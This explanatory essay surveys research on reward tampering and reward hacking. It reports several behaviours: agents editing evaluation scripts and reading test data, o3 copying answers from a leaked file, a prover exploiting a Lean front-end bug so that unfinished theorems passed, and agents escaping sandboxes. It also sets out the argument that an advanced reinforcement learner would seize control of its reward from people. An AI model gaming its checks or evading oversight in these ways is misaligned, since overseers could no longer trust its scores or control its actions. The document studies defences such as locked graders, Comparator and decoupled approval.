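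An agent could cheat by editing the script to report a higher score. It could also let the training code read the test examples and their answers. The script would then correctly report a high score, but the score would no longer measure how well the model handled examples it had never seen.

Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator by computing the score with an untouched copy of the script kept outside the workspace. The agent could still edit the copy inside, but this didn't affect its score. They blocked the test data by making the training code fail with an error when it tried to open those files. They ran each condition with a scripted attacker, which tried both forms of cheating every time, and with ordinary agents, which were told only to improve the score.

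| Condition | How the scripted attacker could cheat | Ordinary agents' runs with successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | Editing the script, reading the test data | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | Reading the test data | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Editing the script | 50% |
| Both | Neither | 0% |

Each of the scripted attacker's methods worked either in all 120 runs of a condition or in none, with both of the language models tested. Locking the evaluator was enough to stop the ordinary agents from cheating because they never tried to read the test data. A more determined agent could still have used that data to cheat.

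The zeros follow almost directly from the design, since an agent can't change a score by editing a file that nobody uses. The 50% is harder to interpret. Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the evaluation script as an attempt to tamper, and their two language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, are small and old. The rate was also 50% for both models and combines two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

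Newer models also take shortcuts in this kind of work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and found that seven agents, including GPT-5.4, used them in 57% of runs on average. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt made little difference overall. Agents took shortcuts in 54% of runs with the rule and 60% without it.

Locking the evaluator made the ordinary agents' runs 25% to 31% longer at the median. In control runs where the agent edited nothing, locking both the evaluator and the test data added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen explain that the ordinary agents evaluated their models more often, which triggered more of the trusted checks.

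The control runs also showed that a mismatch between the reported and trusted scores isn't proof of cheating. With nothing locked, the two scores differed in 11 of 240 control runs, although the agent had changed no files. Atinafu and Cohen therefore counted a run as cheating only if they also had evidence that the agent had edited a script or accessed a forbidden file.

### Removing other shortcuts

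An agent that cannot change its grader might still exploit other files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as searching service logs and speeding up programs. In the basic version, as in many public tests, the workspace contained grading scripts and other files that revealed information about the answers. Thaman then tried four protective measures, separately and together.

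| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or add one-time codes | 5.2% |
| Verify each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and check output strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of tasks without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each measure had independently removed its own share of the exploits, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure was lower, so the measures seem to complement one another.

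In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, but it found a file that already listed the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the file, o3 searched the log properly. Part of the improvement was therefore automatic, because an agent cannot read a file that isn't there. Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules, which could have missed a new kind of exploit in either version.

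Making the tasks harder to solve honestly increased cheating, even though the available shortcuts stayed the same. On the harder versions, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard versions, used them in 1.8% of runs. That increase alone could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. A low exploit rate on easy tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely cheat on difficult work.

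Hiding the grader may also make exploits more likely. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first graded by criteria the agent could not see, so the agent could no longer check its own work. Thaman thinks this made shortcuts more attractive. The later steps also involve different work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the criteria.

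One compromise is to give the agent a practice scorer and keep the final scorer elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read a scorer in its workspace and, in some conditions, edit it. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recalculates the result using data the agent cannot access. The agent can use the practice scorer to improve its work, and a large gap between the two scores is a reason to investigate.

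All of these arrangements depend on the boundary around the grader. Atinafu and Cohen's experiment does not cover agents that break out through the operating system, as OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. The experiment's file log can also miss files opened by a separate program that the training code starts. Once a grader is locked, its security depends on the system that protects the scoring script. Locking helps if that system is easier to secure than the script, or if many tests share it and people maintain it carefully.

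Even if an agent could never tamper with its grader, the grader could still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's ExploitGym scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that got the flag by a forbidden method would have received full marks without any tampering.

### How a theorem can change its meaning

Mathematical proofs allow much stricter grading. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Other parts of Lean help people find and write proofs, but mistakes in those parts can't let an invalid proof through as long as the kernel checks the result.

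The kernel takes the definitions and axioms it receives as given. Suppose a challenge asks for a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 3 and 5 or 11 and 13. A submission could keep the theorem's wording but redefine "prime" to mean "odd", then prove it in a few lines. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because infinitely many pairs of odd numbers differ by 2, but the theorem would no longer be about primes.

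A submission could also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, that infinitely many such pairs exist. The theorem would then follow immediately. Both tricks are rule changes, like rewriting the line of code that updates the counter.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead the checker. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases such as prize competitions, it recommends Comparator, a tool Lean's developers built to judge proofs from untrusted sources.

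Lean's *Comparator* page describes the procedure:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves its proof blank. The solver submits a file with the same theorem and a full proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as data.
3. It checks that everything the statement depends on is the same in both files. Redefining "prime" fails here.
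4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list, usually Lean's three standard ones. The invented axiom fails here.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel. The user can also have a second, separately written kernel check it.

If all of this succeeds, the solver has proved the original statement using only the approved axioms. The guarantee depends on the challenge file being correct, the sandbox being secure and the kernel having no relevant bug. It also depends on nobody having already built the solver's file on the same machine, since code in that file could have altered the challenge.

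### When a prover found a gap

In 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. Rute (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that at least three of its published proofs relied on a bug in an older version of Lean. The bug was in the front end, the part that reads a file and reports errors. A certain combination of commands made the front end skip an unfinished theorem without warning and never send it to the kernel. DeepSeek's check apparently accepted a proof if Lean reported no error.

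According to Rute, the model had learned that this combination worked. Training that rewards whatever the checker accepts also rewards a false proof that passes, so the model could have learned this without any intention to deceive.

Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug. Rute recommended upgrading Lean and rechecking every published proof in several ways. Checking which axioms a proof used would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. A tool that rechecks stored proofs would have missed it, because the false theorem was never stored. Rute expected the correction to lower the model's score on one standard benchmark by less than a percentage point.

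The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator's users were safe. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a more serious bug, which could get a false proof through Comparator as well.

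The researcher who found the second bug had used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The second kernel did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and the researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. Someone who knows a weakness in each of two checkers can design a proof that passes both, even if the checkers are independent and each wrongly accepts only one in a thousand faulty proofs, so that both would accept only one in a million. Independent checkers still help, because the attacker has to find two weaknesses. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on a later release, some of the kernel bugs fixed in that release could affect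 Comparator unless users also ran an outside checker.

Unlike most other graded work, a formal proof contains everything needed to check it again. After the kernel is repaired, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected version. The chess position that o1-preview edited, by contrast, did not show how the pieces had got there. Mathematicians have begun to rely on this kind of checking, and Lean lists new results from 2026 on the Riemann zeta function with formal proofs that pass Comparator.

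### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file matches what its author meant. Rute found that some problems in DeepSeek's benchmark were false as written and others were vacuously true, meaning that their assumptions could never hold. For example, "every natural number less than 0 is prime" is true because there are no such numbers. A prover can get credit for proving such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

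Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a problem may write a different theorem from the one they intended.

The risk is greater when the solver has to supply part of the statement. In Lean's example, the challenge is to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solver fills in an answer and proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The challenge's author expects "true" or "false", but a solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so according to Lean, another verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

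### Feedback that the agent can move

Many tasks have no formal statement that a checker could use. A personal assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's ratings instead. It could raise those ratings by being useful, but also by steering the user towards addictive games. Putting the rating software on a secure server wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant influences the person who gives the ratings.

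Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated world for studying this problem. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always receives the true reward, but REALab drops this assumption for every feedback channel. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room collecting apples, and the distance between two blocks in the room represents its reward. Like the parameter squares in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the blocks are part of the world, so the agent can interfere with them.

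The system moves one of the blocks to display each new reward. If the agent pushes that block, the reading is wrong until the next update. If it pushes the other block, every later reading is wrong too. The researchers evaluate the agent using a separate record of the true reward, which they never show to it.

Formally, the agent takes an action and also submits a query, which is a request for feedback. If S is the state of the world when it does so, S′ is the state that follows and K is the query, then

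true feedback D = δ(S, K)

observed feedback = c(S′, K, D)

The function δ represents the supervisor's judgement, and c represents whatever happens to that judgement on its way to the agent. The agent's action affects S′, so it can also affect the feedback the agent observes.

A standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that imitated a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, which received advice on the value of each action, mostly collected apples but grabbed a block whenever it came close to one.

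Kumar and colleagues accept that some feedback channels may be less exposed than this. For example, a robot in a different room from the computers that calculate its reward may have no practical way to reach them. They expect isolating the channel to be harder when a task requires the agent to talk to the person who judges it. They have no principled way to separate deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

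### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to learn from a channel like this. The supervisor gives an approval score for how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

In ordinary approval learning, the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback channel also corrupts its own score. The agent could ask for approval before acting, but it would have to wait for an answer at every step. In decoupled approval, the agent independently samples two actions from the same policy. It takes the first, asks the supervisor about the second, and learns only about the second.

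Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent receives on that step. An ordinary agent observes 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent can observe four results:

| Action taken | Asks about working | Asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 11 | 10 |

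If the agent tampers half the time, it observes an average score of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. Working still scores higher by 1, the true difference, because tampering inflates both scores by the same amount on average.

The same result holds for any probability of tampering, p. A common learning method, the policy gradient, makes an action more or less likely according to the approval observed for it. In this example, the average push towards tampering is proportional to

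ordinary: p(1 − p)(10 − 1) = 9p(1 − p)

decoupled: p(1 − p)[10p − (1 + 10p)] = −p(1 − p)

The ordinary agent is pushed towards tampering, and the decoupled agent is pushed away from it. The 10 does not appear in the decoupled agent's result, which is the same as it would be with an uncorrupted channel. Uesato and colleagues prove that the results match for any corruption that adds the same amount to the approval of every action the agent might ask about.

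Without that assumption, the agent may learn to tamper more. Suppose tampering instead persuades the supervisor that tampering is good, and so adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. The average approval is then 1 for working and 10p for tampering, where p is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. An agent that tampers half the time sees an average approval of 5 for tampering and learns to do it more, while one that tampers less than a tenth of the time still learns to stop. If corruption can take any form, no algorithm can be sure of learning what the supervisor wants.

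### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
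| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on a secure reward gained nothing by disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so 6% is a rough estimate of how often accidents happen. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. Much of the improvement over the standard agent came from using approval alone, because an agent that considers only the next step has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering by half or more.

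The detector's results show why it is risky to rely on recognising tampering. It caught every tampering episode when the researchers tried it on a separately trained agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks in a less recognisable way and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't need the supervisor to recognise tampering, and in these experiments the supervisor didn't try to penalise tampering.

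The supervisor had to know which actions were good. The approval came from a neural network already trained on the true reward through a secure channel, not from people. A human supervisor who misjudges an action's consequences will teach the agent the same mistake, even if the channel works perfectly. The method also removes only the incentive to tamper. An agent can still damage its feedback channel by accident or while exploring, so a physical or software barrier is also useful.

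The Alignment Newsletter compared decoupled approval with current-reward optimisation, in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function. Uesato and colleagues also see a connection, because an agent that tests plans in a learned world model cannot tamper with its real feedback by imagining an action.

Later work has tested related protections more than decoupling itself. Opryshko and colleagues' 2026 method changes how an agent learns by checking new experiences against a learned reward model. Experiments with language models by Atinafu and Cohen and by Thaman restrict what the agent can reach without changing its training. Their results support locking graders and removing shortcuts, but they don't show whether decoupled approval would work for a language model that can persuade its human supervisor.

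## Goals about the world when the agent's model of it changes

Locked graders protect the signal that measures an agent's performance, and decoupled approval is meant to remove the agent's incentive to corrupt it. Designers can also try to make the goal about the world, so that a false signal does not help the agent. An agent whose goal is a hundred finished jobs, rather than a display showing 100, gains nothing by covering the display with a picture. But the agent needs a model of the world that defines "finished job", and it will revise that model as it learns.

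### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an imaginary agent complete control over what it observes. The world's output passes through a device they call the delusion box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which can replace the world's output with anything the agent likes. They asked which of four agents would use the box.

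| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward included in its observations | Yes, to show itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
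| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides what it could learn |

The reinforcement learner starts out unsure whether it has such a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because a real box can always show a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

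P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent has to be about 67% sure if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% sure if r̄ is 0.9, because it has less to gain when r̄ is higher. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

For the goal-seeking agent, success loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it with the box takes three, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box works.

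The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In the simplified case they analyse, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can lose its perfect reward only if something changes its code, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

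Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a remedy that would work for other goals. He describes his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by his mental picture of them. A film about happy dogs would change what he sees but not his view of how his own dogs are doing.

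An agent can do something similar in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states in that model. If h is the agent's history, q is the model it has learned, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states, then

utility of h = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The agent averages the utility of the worlds it might be in, weighted by how likely each one is.

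Hibbard's main example is a world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, and false otherwise. One time in a hundred, the result is reversed.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

The agent observes s and v but not r, and scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite both observations with any values it chooses, which gives it a delusion box.

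An agent that keeps watching always knows r, because r is the last value of s. If it starts overwriting its observations, it has to calculate s itself, and the random reversals gradually make its calculations unreliable. Its guess is right about 93% of the time on the fifteenth step after its last real observation, about 66% of the time on the ninety-ninth, and eventually no better than chance. The agent gains nothing from pleasant false observations, so it doesn't use the box.

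The agent also has to learn that the box changes only what it sees, so Hibbard gives it a training period. If it overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the real sequence usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. This is evidence that the world continues regardless of what the agent observes.

In a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing its environment, and would lose nothing by using the box. Hibbard demonstrates his approach with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designer also needs some knowledge of the environment in advance, because the goal has to be written before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" begins as a description that the agent must match to something in the model, and the description might fit nothing or several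 things.

The approach needs an accurate model, but Hibbard does not think this is a special weakness. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This answers the worry about wrong predictions, but even a model that predicts everything correctly may not settle which part of it should count as John Smith's health.

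### Tampering with what the reward function sees

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, separates two rewards in a similar way. The inner reward is the one the environment produces, and the observed reward is the one the agent receives after any self-delusion. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is. In their design, the agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function rather than trying to maximise them. A further constraint rules out actions that the agent believes would make this evidence misleading, so the designer does not have to list every way of cheating.

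Everitt and colleagues' later paper on reward tampering calls this problem tampering with the reward function's input. It is separate from changing the function, which current-reward optimisation addresses. If the function scores observations, one chain of influence runs through what the agent sees:

action → observation → reward

The remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, so that the relevant chain becomes

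action → state of the world → reward

This agent still uses observations to choose later actions, so it normally wants them to be accurate. If it covers the display with a picture of the number 100, it knows it has done so and doesn't conclude that a hundred jobs are finished.

This removes the incentive only if the agent's model separates the jobs from the display, the agent correctly predicts how its actions affect each, and the reward function depends on the jobs. Designers can meet these conditions when they write the model themselves, but when the agent learns its own model, they may not know which part of it represents a finished job.

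### A corridor that turns out to be longer

Even a goal that refers to the right part of an agent's model can lose its meaning when the agent replaces the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" for the set of states and objects in an agent's model. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case it cannot tell which states satisfy the goal.

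Designers could avoid this crisis by defining the goal over observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that option because a signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Such a goal therefore gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. A goal about the world avoids that problem but may no longer be defined when the model changes.

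His own method translates the goal from the old model to the new one. It looks for a mapping, φ, that assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state x is then the average utility of the old states y that it might correspond to:

new utility of x = Σ φ(y | x) · old utility of y

To find φ, the method also looks for a mapping in the other direction and tests how well each model can stand in for the other:

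1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the result back and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

It runs the same test starting from the old model and also compares the observations each model predicts for the agent. A search program then adjusts the two mappings to minimize the total mismatch.

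De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best result from ten runs of the search was this:

| New location | Old location it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
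| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the new right end gets a utility of 1, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. The middle location has no clear counterpart, but this doesn't matter because both candidates had a utility of 0.

It would matter for other goals, such as one that valued old location 2 at 1 and old location 3 at −1. The new middle location would then get a utility of about 0.007, although no location in the old corridor was neutral between the two. The agent can act on this average, but nothing in the original goal implies that it is right.

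The mapping depends on the agent's actions and observations, which de Blanc assumes are the same under both models. This could bring back the problem of false signals. Suppose an agent's old model treats the job counter and its display as one thing, and its new model separates them. A counter at 3 behind a picture of the number 100 produces the same observation as a counter that has reached 100. A mapping based on predicted observations would tend to match both states with the old goal state. It could distinguish them only if they responded differently to later actions, for example if the display no longer changed when a job was finished.

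De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also covers only models with a finite number of states, and he leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors.

### Can a physical structure hold a goal in place?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of de Blanc's employer, have used a thought experiment about diamond to study the same problem. In it, an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its first model of physics is built from atoms, and its designers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The agent then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and adopts a model in which these are the basic objects.

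If the goal requires the agent to search its new model for basic objects called carbon atoms, it will find none. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of the new physics. If that physics is right, the agent counts zero diamond whatever it does, so that possibility does not affect its choices. It will act entirely on the remaining 0.1% chance that carbon atoms are basic, and may do very strange things to the world it believes in.

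Diamond looks like a promising basis for a goal because the agent cannot change the physical laws that hold it together. Sims's creatures could exploit an error in simulated physics, but no change to a program alters how real carbon atoms bond. Diamond can also still be identified when the agent's theory of physics changes. A description in terms of the new particles still contains clusters that behave like carbon atoms, and some of them still form the same lattice, just as the longer corridor still has a right end.

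The weak point is the description that connects the goal to the structure. A definition that mentions only the lattice also fits silicon, whose atoms have the same arrangement. Requiring six protons in each nucleus excludes silicon but raises a question that couldn't be stated in terms of the old model. Carbon-14 also has six protons, but half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whoever asked for diamond may not have decided whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts, or for how long.

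A designer might instead require the agent to keep its original concepts. If every hypothesis it can consider is about atoms, the goal always applies to something. But when the agent finds evidence of protons, it will either become confused or invent a complicated arrangement of atoms that would produce the same observations. "Diamond" would then refer to part of that invented arrangement and might no longer pick out any real diamond.

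A physical law can therefore determine what is true about diamond, but not what an agent's word "diamond" refers to. An agent that gets the reference wrong has not tampered with anything, and it may honestly pursue its goal as translated into its new model.

In its technical research agenda, MIRI concluded more broadly that because goals are hard to specify, people need a way to build agents that reliably learn what to value. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI included "generalizable environmental goals" among eight research topics. They asked how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of their environment, when common training methods define goals in terms of sensory data.

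Learning the goal from examples has the same problem. A person who labels objects as diamond or glass has to use some test. If the test was right every time, the labels fit "diamond" and "whatever passes the test" equally well.

### What past rewards cannot settle

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based a 2022 argument in AI Magazine on this ambiguity. An example in The Conversation illustrates their point with a box that displays a number for how good the world is and a camera pointed at the box. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses "distal model" for the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and "proximal model" for the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit every past reward, so those rewards don't change the agent's initial odds between them.

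Putting a piece of paper in front of the camera separates the two. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model only a 1% chance, the box normally shows 0.6, and the test costs at most one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can raise its reward to 1 and gain 0.4 on every later step. With N steps left, the test is worth about

0.01 × 0.4 × N = 0.004N

This exceeds the loss of 0.6 once more than 150 steps remain. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test even a hypothesis it considers unlikely, and the test will rule out the model that its designers wanted it to adopt.

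Cohen says that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to make sure nobody could interfere with its reward, because even slightly more certainty would increase its expected total reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the paper concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

Cohen restates the six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and discusses how agents might avoid them.

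| Assumption | An agent that might avoid it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | One that can earn its reward without asking where the reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and plans accordingly | One that stays close to human behaviour, or is pessimistic under uncertainty |
| It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | A chess program that has only ever seen chess boards |
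| Testing the two models is cheap | One that cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do whatever no theoretical argument rules out | One sealed off together with its operator for the whole task |
| If a game can be won, it can beat a weaker player | Cohen considers this very unlikely |

The first four concern whether the agent will test its reward signal and come to pursue it, and the last two whether it could then take control from people. A reader could accept the first four and still doubt the final conclusion.

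Hibbard's designer writes a goal about the world, so the agent would learn something about its camera from the test with the paper, but nothing about its goal. Cohen's agent is a reinforcement learner that has to learn its goal from reward, so the same test changes what it pursues. Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for tampering with the reward function's input works only in a known environment, because people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Hibbard would let the agent learn its model, but then the goal's description has to match the right part of that model.

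### Replies to the argument

Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Cohen discusses in an interview with Hear This Idea, argues that reward strengthens some behaviour during training, but the resulting agent need not think about reward or try to obtain it. One of the interviewers compares this to breeding the dog that performs best at a task. Its descendants may be good at the task without knowing that anyone selected them for it.

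Cohen accepts something close to this for chess, where he thinks an agent might never take the proximal model seriously, but not for agents that must learn new tasks as they go. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can do well only by learning what raises the score and then doing it. It must therefore treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with those observations.

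Critics answer that an agent can understand where its reward comes from without wanting to control the source. A monk, for example, may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. A reader commenting on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* gives the similar example of a mathematician who refuses a drug that would make them feel they had solved a famous problem. The reader argues that people learn by some combination of ordinary methods, so some such combination must be able to produce an agent that refuses.

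Cohen's essay attributes much of this resistance to inborn instincts, which a pure reinforcement learner would not have. His critics reply that their account already includes inborn reward circuits. The human examples show that an agent can understand its reward without pursuing it, but not how to train a machine that reliably behaves this way.

Evidence from language models partly supports Cohen's first assumption. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied behaved very differently depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a detailed but wrong theory of their scorer. Neither case shows an agent inferring from its own rewards that the signal matters rather than the task, which is the further step in the thought experiment.

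### Later attempts

An interviewer asked Cohen whether designers could show the agent the piece of paper during training and mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button that marks it as false. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he said he would like to see people study this.

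His own proposals mostly break one of the other assumptions. In a 2021 design called Boxed Myopic AI, a human operator and the agent stay sealed off together until an episode ends, and the agent cares only about reward within that episode. Any effect it has on the outside world comes afterwards, too late to increase that reward. The design limits the agent to tasks it can complete this way, and according to the essay, few developers are likely to accept the inconvenience unless a law requires it.

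The bucket in Opryshko and colleagues' 2026 tomato gridworld is a small delusion box because it makes every tomato look watered. Their agent resisted the bucket only with the help of a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes, so the agent never had to learn the difference between a watered tomato and one that only looks watered.
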